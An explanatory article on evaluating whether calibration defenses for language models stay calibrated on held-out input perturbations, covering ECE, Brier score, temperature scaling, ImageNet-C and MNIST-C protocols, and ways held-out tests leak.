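# Testing whether calibration defenses hold on unseen perturbations: held-out perturbation types and worst-case calibration error

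## What does it mean for confidence to stay calibrated when the input changes?

A predictor is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Here, the predictions of interest are its answers to questions, and its *confidence* is the probability it gives to its own answer being correct.

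A *defense* is any training or recalibration method that aims to keep a model's confidence matched to its accuracy when a user misspells a question, rewords it, pastes it in an odd format or tries to make the model fail. A defense that works on the misspellings its developers trained on may not work on a change they didn't anticipate. Testing this requires a way to score calibration and a careful definition of what counts as a change to the input.

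### Confidence and calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, defined perfect calibration as a condition on every confidence level at once:

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the correct one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of 100 answers with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. This condition applies to groups of answers and, as Brom (2026) points out in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, gives a user no information about any single answer. Calibration is also separate from accuracy. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) give the example of a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and gets 70% right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user identify which answers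 to distrust.

Calibration matters most where software acts on a model's confidence. A company might let a model answer customer tickets whenever its confidence exceeds 0.9 and pass the rest to a person. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, measured Laya, a small open model that picks one option from a list, on questions with eleven or more options. Its mean confidence was 0.947, but its accuracy was 72.2%. A system with this gap would not crash, but it would send out wrong answers more often than anyone expects. Developers seldom publish the figures that would warn a buyer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

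Testers usually measure confidence in one of two ways, the first of which uses the probabilities the model assigns to its answer. At each step, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. For multiple-choice questions, *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) averages the log-probabilities of the tokens in each answer code, such as "A)", and rescales across the options. The option with the largest result is the answer, and that result is its confidence. For free text, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) takes the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, so that length alone doesn't lower an answer's confidence.

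*Stated confidence* is a number the tester asks the model to give along with its answer. Collecting it requires no access to the model's internals, so it can be used with the many commercial models that do not expose them. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), for instance, prompts the model for a letter from A to D and a probability from 0 to 100.

These readings can differ widely, and even the token probability of the same answer can change with the text before it. Kim and Kang fixed the answers of five open models on four question sets and changed only the text that preceded each answer when they read its probability. Mean token confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Tests of a defense should therefore use the same reading for clean and altered inputs, since otherwise a change of method could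 be mistaken for an effect of the typos.

### Scoring the mismatch

The usual measure is *expected calibration error*, or ECE. The tester sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence, compares mean confidence with accuracy inside each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

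Most studies use ten or fifteen bins of equal width. Three are enough to do by hand. Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

| Confidence bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 10 | 0.30 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 0.55 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 60 | 0.90 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.090 |

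The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 0.115, or 11.5%. Overall, the model is right 64% of the time with a mean confidence of 73.5%, a difference of 9.5 points. ECE is larger because the model is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident elsewhere, and taking absolute values stops those errors from cancelling. ECE is never smaller than the difference between overall confidence and overall accuracy. Its main flaws as an estimate are that it depends on the bins and is biased upward in small samples.

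Researchers report other scores beside expected calibration error (ECE) because a model can reach an ECE of zero even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated a predictor that gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 on a task where half the answers are right, and its ECE was 0.00. A defense that flattened every confidence toward the average accuracy would also score very well on ECE, but it would be useless for deciding which answers to check.

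The *Brier score* catches this. With $c_i$ the confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ equal to 1 if it is right and 0 if not,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Xia and colleagues' constant predictor scores 0.25, as poor as a coin flip deserves. The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a predictor gets its best expected score by giving the true probability. If an answer has a true chance $q$ of being right, the expected penalty for confidence $c$ is

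$$q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2 = (c-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

which is smallest at $c=q$. The term $(c-q)^2$ is the cost of miscalibration. The term $q(1-q)$ is the cost of being unsure, and a model lowers it by telling likely answers from unlikely ones.

The hand-worked model shows that ECE and the Brier score can move in opposite directions. If each answer carries exactly its bin's mean confidence, the Brier score is about 0.227. Replacing all 100 confidences with 0.64, the overall accuracy, lowers ECE from 0.115 to zero but raises the Brier score to 0.230, so the miscalibrated model was a little more useful by that measure.

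The Brier score cannot replace ECE either, because it also depends on accuracy. A model that always gives 0.8 confidence and is right 80% of the time has a Brier score of 0.16, while one that always gives 0.6 and is right 60% of the time has a score of 0.24. If typos moved a model from the first case to the second, its Brier score would worsen by half even though it stayed perfectly calibrated.

Brier scores from different papers may not be comparable, because the score can be computed in more than one way. Yu and colleagues, like Brom, sum the squared errors over all the answer options instead of scoring only the chosen one. Assigning 25% to each of four options scores 0.1875 in the two-outcome form above and 0.75 in theirs.

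*Negative log-likelihood* (NLL) is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i(\text{correct answer})$$

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is also a proper scoring rule, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. The penalty is 0.69 when the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5, and rises to 9.2 when that probability is 0.0001. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, list this as its drawback, since a few extreme cases can dominate the average. NLL also needs a probability for the correct answer even when the model chose another, so it suits answer probabilities better than stated confidence.

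### Changing the input

A *perturbation* is a change to an input that leaves its correct answer unchanged. Take the question "Which planet has the most moons?"

| Perturbation type | Family | Altered text |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped letters | Spelling noise | Which palnet has the msot moons? |
| Paraphrase | Rewording | Of all the planets, which one do the most moons orbit? |
| All capitals | Formatting | WHICH PLANET HAS THE MOST MOONS? |
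| Unrelated sentence | Added context | My cousin bought a telescope last week. Which planet has the most moons? |

A *type* is one kind of change, and a *family* is a group of related types. For example, swapped letters, missing letters and hits on a neighbouring key are all types of spelling noise. How to group types into families is a matter of judgment. Tran's (2026) *perturber*, a catalogue of 68 text perturbations in 11 families, groups capitalization changes with look-alike characters, but someone else might group them with formatting changes. These choices matter when a tester wants to claim that a whole family is new to a defense.

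*Severity* is how strongly a tester applies a perturbation type. In their French benchmark, Yu and colleagues put typos into 5% of the words for low severity and 10% for high, and the high version keeps every typo from the low one. Severity measures how much the text is edited, not how much accuracy the model loses. One of their six models, Gemma-3-27B, lost less accuracy under high-severity typos than under low-severity ones. Severity is also hard to compare across types, since a 10% typo rate has no obvious equivalent for paraphrases.

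Testers assume that the correct answer stays the same when the input changes, and they have to check this. Removing the apostrophe from the French *d'eux* ("of them") produces *deux* ("two"), so Yu and colleagues excluded such cases and had human reviewers audit a sample of the rest. Tran had a language model judge whether each altered text kept its meaning. Formatting changes passed every time, while word-level changes, which include typos and dropped words, passed 74% of the time. If the meaning has shifted, a wrong answer may not be the model's fault, and a calibration error computed on such items partly measures the tester's mistakes.

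Perturbations also differ in who or what picks them. A *corruption* is a change made without regard to the model, like the typos of a hurried user. An *attack* is a change that someone chooses because it makes the model fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, drew this line for image classifiers. For corruptions they average the classifier's accuracy over a set $C$ of changes; against attacks the relevant quantity is the minimum over all small changes $\delta$ within some budget $b$:

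$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\bigl[P(f(c(x)) = y)\bigr] \qquad \text{versus} \qquad \min_{\|\delta\| < b} P(f(x+\delta) = y)$$

The same kind of edit can be made at random or chosen to do the most damage. Brom put random typos into 10% of the words of Portuguese requests, and the accuracy of a fine-tuned version of Laya fell from 97.3% to 94.4%. A single typo per request, chosen by a search for the most damaging one, changed the model's decision on 27.5% of 200 items.

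### When accuracy falls and confidence does not follow

Suppose a model gets 80% of clean questions right with a mean confidence of 82%. When its users start to make typos, its accuracy falls to 60%, but its mean confidence falls only to 78%.

The model's confidence fell by 4 points when it needed to fall by 22. The model was overconfident by 2 points on clean questions and is overconfident by 18 on misspelled ones, so its ECE on the misspelled questions must be at least 0.18 whatever bins the tester picks. If its confidence had also dropped to 60%, the model would have become less useful but stayed calibrated, so keeping calibration under perturbation is a more modest goal than keeping accuracy. It also differs from keeping confidence constant, because a model whose confidence stays the same under typos becomes miscalibrated as soon as the typos lower its accuracy.

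In Yu and colleagues' benchmark, the answers that Qwen3-14B gave with confidence between 0.4 and 0.5 had a mean confidence near 46% on both the original and the heavily altered questions, but their accuracy was 50.9% on the originals and 33.6% on the altered ones. The model's overall ECE still fell slightly, from 6.5% to 6.0%, while its Brier score got worse. A tester who looked only at overall ECE would have concluded that the alterations did no harm to calibration.

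### Temperature scaling and other defenses

The simplest repair divides all of a model's logits $z_k$ by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before softmax:

$$q_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

With logits of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A temperature of 2 gives 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The confidence changes but the accuracy does not, because the top option stays the same. Guo and colleagues choose the $T$ that minimizes NLL on data held out from training. This reduced ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% on one image classifier. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the poor calibration of language models after training on human feedback.

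Temperature scaling assumes that future inputs resemble the data used to fit $T$. In the invented example, a temperature fitted to clean questions would correct the 2 points of overconfidence there but leave most of the 18 points on misspelled questions. A temperature strong enough for the misspelled questions would make the model's confidence far too low on clean ones. Ovadia and colleagues found that the ECE of temperature-scaled image classifiers grew markedly as corruptions became more severe. But Yu and colleagues found that temperatures fitted on unaltered French text still lowered ECE on altered text for all six of their models, though this was a mild test, since the alterations lowered accuracy by less than two points on average.

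Other defenses act during training. Developers may train on perturbed copies of the data alongside the clean ones, or add a consistency loss, which penalizes the model for giving different outputs to two versions of the same input. Recalibration after training can also be more flexible than fitting a single temperature. For example, Khan and Misri fit a separate temperature for each group of questions.

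Papers on such methods tend to give a single number. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), for example, reports that training for robustness to paraphrase lowered the ECE of guard models, which screen text for unsafe content, by up to 40%. How informative such a figure is depends on which changes the testers tried and how they combined the errors from different types and severities into one value. Which perturbations should we test a defense on, and which summary of the error should we trust?

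## How does a test on held-out perturbations work?

To see how a defense handles unforeseen perturbations, a tester has to withhold some perturbation types from it and use them only in a final test. Image researchers worked out this design between 2018 and 2020, and most of its rules carry over to text.

### ImageNet-C and its rule

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and compare image classifiers. Hendrycks and Dietterich built the benchmark ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption, each at five severities, to ImageNet's validation images. This gives 75 corrupted versions of every image. The types fall into four categories, which serve as the families.

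| Category | Types in the test | Extra type for validation |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

The benchmark's main rule is that researchers should not train a network on the 15 test corruptions, and that anyone who does should say so. The benchmark is meant to measure how a classifier handles corruptions it has never seen. Training on other distortions, such as uniform noise, is allowed, and developers can use the four extra corruption types for tuning. The first version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), already included these extra types and a warning that fitting the test types would make researchers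 overestimate robustness.

ImageNet-C scores a classifier $f$ on corruption type $c$ by its *corruption error*, which adds up the classifier's error rates $E$ over the five severities $s$ and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an early deep network:

$$\text{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

Dividing by AlexNet's error rate puts easy and hard corruptions on one scale. Suppose AlexNet's error rate is 80% on fog and 40% on brightness changes. A new classifier with error rates of 60% and 30% has a corruption error of 75% on both, although its error rate fell by 20 points on fog and only 10 on brightness. Without the division, hard types like fog would dominate the average. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average corruption error over the 15 types. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7%, so on average it makes roughly three quarters as many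 mistakes as AlexNet on these corruptions.

A second version of the score subtracts each network's error on clean images before dividing. By this measure ResNet-50 scores 105%, so corruption raises its error slightly more than it raises AlexNet's. Most of ResNet-50's apparent robustness came from its lower error on clean images. Similarly, a defended model may look well calibrated on perturbed text only because it was already well calibrated on clean text.

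Dividing by a baseline does not work as well for expected calibration error (ECE), because an undefended model's ECE can be close to zero, while AlexNet's error rates never are. A defense that raises ECE from 0.01 to 0.02 gets a ratio of 2, which looks very bad. One that lowers ECE from 0.20 to 0.15 gets a ratio of 0.75, even though that change matters far more to a user. Reporting the two ECEs side by side is safer.

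### Rusak's brackets

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, trained on Gaussian noise, which is one of the 15 test types. They put a score in brackets whenever a training corruption was also in the test, and reported a second score that left out the three noise types.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Accuracy on all 15 types | Accuracy on the 12 types that are not noise |
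|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Gaussian noise, one strength | (49.4%) | 47.1% |
| Gaussian noise, several strengths | (49.2%) | 45.2% |

The bracketed scores show gains of about ten points, but on the types that are not noise, the gains are 4.8 and 2.9 points. Rusak and colleagues also trained a network on speckle noise, taken from the extra set. Its score of 46.4% is not bracketed because speckle noise is not among the 15 test types. This follows the rule as written, though speckle noise looks much like the noise types in the test.

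The brackets show what a network trained on, but not how its developers chose it. Rusak and colleagues trained networks with different strengths of Gaussian noise and carried forward the one that scored best on ImageNet-C. They therefore used the benchmark to choose the noise strength, which affects both columns of the table. A protocol therefore has to cover selection as well as training.

### The protocol for a calibration defense

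1. List the perturbation families, the types in each and their severities. Check that the altered questions keep their correct answers.
2. Split the families into training, validation and test families. Split the questions too, so that no question appears in two parts, whether clean or altered.
3. Train the defense on clean questions and on the training families.
4. Choose hyperparameters (settings such as the strength of a consistency loss) and fit any temperature, using only the training and validation families and clean questions.
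5. Freeze everything, including the prompt, the way of reading confidence and the ECE bins.
6. Test once on the test family and on clean questions.
7. Go back to step 2 with a different test family, and continue until every family has had its turn.
8. Report clean inputs, each held-out family and each severity separately, beside the same figures for the undefended model.

Step 1 requires care. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) uses a typo generator that never changes words like "not" and "without", since a typo there could reverse the answer. The unrelated sentences that Delaunay adds share no content words with the statement the model has to judge.

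Step 2 splits the questions because a model may remember a question even after it has been altered. If the training set contains "Which planet has the most moons?" and the test set contains a paraphrase, the model could be confident and right because it has learned the answer. Yu and colleagues kept every French question and its two altered versions on the same side of their split, and also kept questions from a shared passage together. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, went further and held out a perturbation family and a set of questions at once. They fitted a small statistical predictor of when a rewording would turn a right answer into a wrong one. This isn't a calibration defense, but the test has the same structure. For each of six families, they divided 500 questions into five parts and fitted the predictor without the held-out family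 or any version of the test questions.

Step 4 uses a separate validation family rather than held-out questions altered in ways the defense already knows. The reasoning comes from domain generalization, which trains models on data from several sources, called domains, and tests them on a new one. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) points out that choosing settings is a kind of learning and needs an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data. Validating on the training domains assumes that the test domain resembles them. Leaving out each training domain in turn assumes only that the training and test domains come from the same wider population of domains. For a calibration defense, the setting that does best on familiar typos may be the one that fits those typos most closely, whereas one that does best on an unfamiliar family has transferred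 to at least one new kind of perturbation.

Some defenses are fitted only on unperturbed inputs. Yu and colleagues fitted one temperature per model on 840 unaltered questions and applied it to the other 3,360 in their original, lightly altered and heavily altered forms. Because they used no altered questions for fitting, a single test was enough, and they didn't have to repeat it with a different type of alteration held out each time.

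### Five text families, worked through

Suppose the five perturbation families are spelling noise, rewording, formatting, added context and conflicting instructions (such as a line telling the model to ignore the question). *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) uses similar families and groups them by whether they change the surface of the text, its surroundings or the task instructions. The five families here cover all three groups. The defense has one hyperparameter with four candidate values.

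| Round | Training families | Validation family | Test family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Formatting, context, instructions | Rewording | Spelling |
| 2 | Context, instructions, spelling | Formatting | Rewording |
| 3 | Instructions, spelling, rewording | Context | Formatting |
| 4 | Spelling, rewording, formatting | Instructions | Context |
| 5 | Rewording, formatting, context | Spelling | Instructions |

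In each round, the tester trains four models, one for each candidate value, and fits a temperature for each on clean validation questions and the validation family. The tester keeps the model with the best Brier score on that data and evaluates only that model on the test family. Choosing by ECE alone could favor a model that gives every answer the same confidence. Five rounds take 4 × 5 = 20 training runs. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their whole study three times with new random choices, including hyperparameters, because a method can win through a lucky search. Doing the same here would take 60 runs.

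If each family has two types at three severities, it has six test cells. The chosen model in each round is tested on six held-out cells and one clean cell, so five rounds make 35. The undefended model is the same in every round, so it needs only one pass over all 30 perturbed cells and the clean one, which makes 31. At 1,000 questions a cell, the whole test takes 66,000 answers. Also scoring the defended models on the families the defense trained on, to see how much worse it does on new ones, raises their count from 35 cells to 125.

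Real tests are seldom this regular. *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (2026) applies five types of character-level perturbation at four rates each and four types of word-level perturbation at three rates each, for 32 noise conditions per benchmark.

The 20-run version chooses each setting using only one validation family, and a setting that suits rewording may work poorly on the other families. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe a more reliable method, in which every family outside the test takes a turn as the validation family and the best setting is then used for a final training run on all of those families. With four candidate values, that takes 16 runs plus one final run per round, or 85 in all.

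Almost half of those runs are duplicates. A model trained without spelling noise or rewording can help choose the setting in both round 1, through its score on rewording, and round 2, through its score on spelling noise. There are ten such pairs of families, so 40 runs plus five final ones are enough. Each round's final model has trained on every family except the test one, so no unfamiliar family is left for fitting its temperature. The tester has to set it from the temperatures fitted in the earlier runs, perhaps by averaging them.

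*OoD-Bench* (2021) replaced leave-one-domain-out validation with a single separate validation domain, partly to avoid the extra training and partly because leaving out one of only two training domains removes much of the training data.

### Four grades of novelty

"Held-out" can mean several things. Take a defense that trained on questions with swapped letters in 5% and 10% of the words:

| Grade | Example of a test |
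|---|---|
| New inputs, seen type | Swapped letters in 10% of the words of new questions |
| New severity | Swapped letters in 20% of the words of new questions |
| New type in a seen family | Missing letters in new questions |
| New family | Paraphrases of new questions |

A good score at one grade is weak evidence about performance at the grades below it in the table. For example, a defense that handles more typos than its training included may still not handle paraphrases.

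Authors don't always state the grade, so readers often have to work it out. *BIRD* (2025) reverses the roles in ImageNet-C by training networks on the 15 standard types and testing on the four extra ones. The two sets don't overlap, but each extra type belongs to a category the networks trained on, so this tests new types in seen families. *Guarding the Meaning* tests its paraphrase-trained guard models on four styles they had not seen, including legalese and pirate talk. These are also new types in a seen family, because all four are paraphrases.

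The study by Hu and colleagues is harder to classify. They say they hold out families, but two of their six families, "it-cleft" and "wh-cleft", both rearrange a sentence to stress one part of it ("It was Mary who called", "What Mary did was call"). When one of them is the test family, the other is still in the training data, so that round is probably closer to testing a new type in a seen family.

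All four grades describe what is new to the *defense*, but the underlying model may already have been trained on the perturbation. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched a dataset of web images and easily found pictures with the kinds of noise, blur and compression in ImageNet-C. Web training data already includes these corruptions, so a network's good score on them may owe little to generalization. Li and colleagues therefore created six artificial distortions that a web crawl would rarely contain, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures.

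Language models have the same problem, since the web text they are pretrained on contains many typos and capital letters. The comparison with the undefended model in step 8 partly addresses this. Both models share the same pretraining, so any gain by the defended model on a held-out family comes from the defense.

### How a held-out test leaks

A test family stops being held out as soon as its scores influence the defense, and this can happen without anyone training on it.

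Early stopping is a common way to tune on the test family. A developer who tracks ECE on that family during training and saves the model when ECE is lowest has used the test to choose the training length. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call any choice of settings on the test domain *oracle selection*. They reported such results only with 20 test-domain evaluations per algorithm, a fixed training length and no early stopping, and even then did not consider it a valid way to benchmark. They note that without limits, a developer could train on the test domain. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) cites their finding that most of the reported gains on one image task, Colored MNIST, vanish when the test domain is not used for selection.

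Choosing a *method* by its results on the test families is easier to overlook. Suppose a team tries five defenses, tunes each one without using the held-out family, and publishes the one with the lowest ECE on that family. If all five are equally good and each measured ECE varies by chance with a standard deviation of about one percentage point, the winner will on average look about 1.2 points better than it is. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) measured the leak from oracle selection as the gap in accuracy between oracle and ordinary selection, and found that it shrinks as the number of test domains grows. Fitting several unfamiliar domains by luck is harder than fitting one, which is another reason to rotate the families, as long as the team settles on a method before it looks at any of the results.

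Information about a held-out perturbation can also leak through the data used to fit a recalibration map. Khan and Misri fitted a map from stated to corrected confidence on clean text, then put the text in capital letters. On the capitals, the model's macro-ECE, an average of separate ECEs, was 0.260 without a map, 0.169 with the clean-text map and 0.116 with a map refitted on the capitals. The 0.116 indicates the limit of what this kind of map could do. Only the 0.169 measures performance on an unforeseen change. It is slightly optimistic because they fitted and applied the map on the same questions, but the effect is probably small, since a map of this kind has only a few parameters.

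Sometimes the tool that makes the perturbations causes the leak. *Guarding the Meaning* used a language model to produce its training paraphrases, and warns that the test sets may share stylistic patterns with them. ImageNet-C has a mild form of this problem. All its images were saved as JPEGs, so an image with added noise also has traces of JPEG compression, which is itself one of the 15 perturbation types. A text pipeline that strips punctuation from everything it alters would have the same problem. A defense trained on its "typo" data would also learn about missing punctuation, so a later test on missing punctuation would not measure performance on an unseen perturbation.

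Perturbation types with different names may also change an image in nearly the same way. Rusak and colleagues discuss AugMix, a training method whose developers removed the operations that overlap with ImageNet-C, such as contrast and brightness. One of the remaining operations reduces the number of colours in an image, which still makes it look much like a JPEG-compressed image.

Finally, a developer may make design decisions before splitting the data. Hu and colleagues fitted their predictor without the held-out family, but they had already used the same set of questions to choose which layers of the network to measure. They acknowledge that their held-out scores are not a fully external test of that choice. A similar problem arises when a developer has read about a perturbation family before designing a defense, and no split can remove the influence of that knowledge. The most a tester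 can do is record which decisions came before the split.

### What researchers still follow

The rule against training on the test corruptions has lasted best. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) uses its corruption benchmarks only for testing, still reports mCE, and adds two newer image sets with 10 and 12 further corruption types. Reporting results by severity is also common. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026), which studies calibrated uncertainty on images, freezes its trained networks and averages its scores at each severity, counting clean images as severity zero.

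Researchers have been less careful with the validation types. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* tests on all 19 types, the standard 15 and the extra four. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) labels four types as validation types but still includes them in its average. Including the extra types does not invalidate a result if nobody tuned on them, but the averages are not comparable with those over 15 types, and a developer who wants to beat them has no types left to tune on. *Later Is Better* (2026) takes a better approach, reporting the standard 15 throughout and running the other four separately to check that the 15 were not a favourable selection. Its method for speeding up image models gained 1.66 points of accuracy on the four and 1.17 on the 15.

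Studies of language models have used parts of this design. Yu and colleagues separate fitting from testing and report results separately for clean, lightly altered and heavily altered inputs. Hu and colleagues rotate the held-out family. Delaunay measures calibration under typos in 5%, 10% and 20% of words, added sentences and stripped punctuation, but does not test a defense. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning* (2026) trains 14 versions of each model on different perturbed data, but does not test the versions trained on a mixture against single perturbation types, so a reader can't tell which types the mixture helped with. *Guarding the Meaning* comes closest to the full protocol, since it trains on some perturbations and tests on others. On the unseen styles, however, it measures only how often the model's verdict flips, and it measures ECE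 on an ordinary benchmark without paraphrases. None of these studies trains a defense on some families of perturbation and then reports its calibration error on a family it left out.

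## Why do scores on seen perturbations overstate a defense's value?

Suppose a team trains a defense on misspelled questions, and expected calibration error (ECE) on new misspelled questions falls from 15% to 3%. Users who make typos will benefit. But users also drop words, paste in broken tables and type in capitals. Whether the defense helps in those cases depends on how it reduced the error, which the score on misspelled questions doesn't show.

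### Two parts of a gain

Let $E_0(c)$ be the undefended model's error on perturbation type $c$. Let $E_{\text{with}}(c)$ be the error after training the defense on a list of types that includes $c$, and $E_{\text{without}}(c)$ the error after training the same defense on the same list minus $c$. Then

$$\underbrace{E_0(c) - E_{\text{with}}(c)}_{\text{gain on a seen type}} = \underbrace{E_0(c) - E_{\text{without}}(c)}_{\text{transferable gain}} + \underbrace{E_{\text{without}}(c) - E_{\text{with}}(c)}_{\text{specific gain}}$$

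The transferable gain is the gain the defense would have achieved on $c$ without training on it. The specific gain is the additional gain from training on $c$. A test on seen types measures only the total gain, which could be all transferable, all specific, or a mix of the two. Separating them requires a defense trained without $c$, which rotating the held-out families provides.

If a company's users only make typos, the specific gain from training on typos counts in full. The seen score is too high by exactly the specific gain when a reader uses it to judge how the defense handles changes that the developers did not train on. The transferable gain can be negative if training on other types makes the model worse on $c$. Khan and Misri's capital-letters test fits this scheme, since their clean-text map achieved 63% of the improvement from a map refitted on capitals.

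### What transferred in MNIST-C

Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, measured all three quantities, using accuracy instead of calibration error. They started with 31 ways of corrupting MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. A small network trained on clean digits averaged 90.4% accuracy on the corrupted ones. Fine-tuning it (continuing the training) on all 31 corruptions raised the average to 98.0%. When they fine-tuned on 30 corruptions at a time and tested each network on the one left out, the average accuracy was 91.7%.

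The gain on seen types was therefore 7.6 points, but only 1.3 points, about a sixth, transferred to unseen types, even though each network had trained on 30 other corruptions. The remaining 6.3 points were specific to the types seen in training.

Mu and Gilmer chose 15 of the 31 corruptions for their public benchmark, aiming for a varied set, and published separate results for each. Here are six of them, with the split worked out:

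| Corruption | Clean training only | Trained on the other 30 | Trained on all 31 | Transferable gain | Specific gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate (shift the digit) | 56.3% | 87.4% | 96.9% | +31.1 | +9.5 |
| Canny edges (outline only) | 67.2% | 74.0% | 95.7% | +6.8 | +21.7 |
| Fog | 91.7% | 96.6% | 96.4% | +4.9 | −0.2 |
| Motion blur | 93.7% | 94.7% | 97.6% | +1.0 | +2.9 |
| Scale (resize the digit) | 96.0% | 85.4% | 97.5% | −10.6 | +12.1 |
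| Stripe (invert a vertical band) | 91.5% | 75.4% | 98.2% | −16.1 | +22.8 |
| Average of all 15 | 90.7% | 92.2% | 97.5% | +1.5 | +5.3 |

Performance on six of the 15 corruptions got worse when the network trained on all the others, though the loss was tiny for spatter and shot noise. The average gain comes entirely from shifted digits. Performance on the other 14 omitted corruptions fell by 0.6 points on average.

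Related corruptions in the training set, which included shearing, rotating and resizing, don't fully explain the gain on shifted digits, because resized digits also had related corruptions in training and lost more than ten points. The drop on stripes may also come from a related corruption in training. The training set included fully inverted digits, and a network that has learned to read those may misread a digit that is inverted only in the middle. This is a guess, since Mu and Gilmer do not offer an explanation.

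Three networks trained against pixel-level attacks made 2.1 to 2.4 times as many errors on the benchmark as the ordinary network. One of them resists attacks by treating every pixel as either black or white, with a cut-off near the middle. This works on MNIST, where most pixels are close to black or white, as long as the attacker can only change each pixel a little. This network classified 44.6% of brightened digits correctly, compared with 97.3% for the ordinary network, probably because brightening pushes the background past the cut-off.

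In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) had earlier found an even larger gap between seen and unseen distortions. They trained networks from scratch on distorted photographs from 16 categories, and the networks beat human observers on the distortions they had trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed at chance on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount. The two kinds of noise look much alike to people.

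These results all concern accuracy. Calibration would hold if confidence fell as much as accuracy did, but there is reason to doubt that confidence will fall that much.

### How a defense can learn the marks of one perturbation

Typos often produce non-words such as "palnet", which a model can easily detect. Training on misspelled questions could therefore teach a model to lower its confidence when it detects a non-word, without making it better at judging whether it knows the answer.

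A hypothetical model correctly answers 85% of clean questions, 65% of misspelled questions and 65% of questions with a word missing. Before any defense, its mean confidence drops slightly, from 86% on clean questions to 80% on each altered kind. The developers then fine-tune it on clean and misspelled questions, rewarding it for confidence that matches its accuracy.

| Questions | Accuracy | Confidence before | Confidence after | Overconfidence before | Overconfidence after |
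|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85% | 86% | 85% | 1 point | 0 |
| Misspelled (seen) | 65% | 80% | 65% | 15 points | 0 |
| Word missing (held out) | 65% | 80% | 84% | 15 points | 19 points |

In the training data, every question without non-words was clean, and the model got 85% of those right. The simplest rule that fits is to give 65% confidence when there are non-words and 85% otherwise. "Which planet the most moons?" is missing a word but contains no non-words, so the model treats it almost like a clean question. The rule has replaced most of the model's earlier, less specific reaction to odd text, and overconfidence on questions with missing words rises by 4 points.

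If the developers had also trained on missing words, they would probably have removed the overconfidence there too. The 15-point gain on missing words would then be the sum of a transferable gain of −4 and a specific gain of 19. With or without that extra training, a tester who scored only the types in the training set would report a perfect defense.

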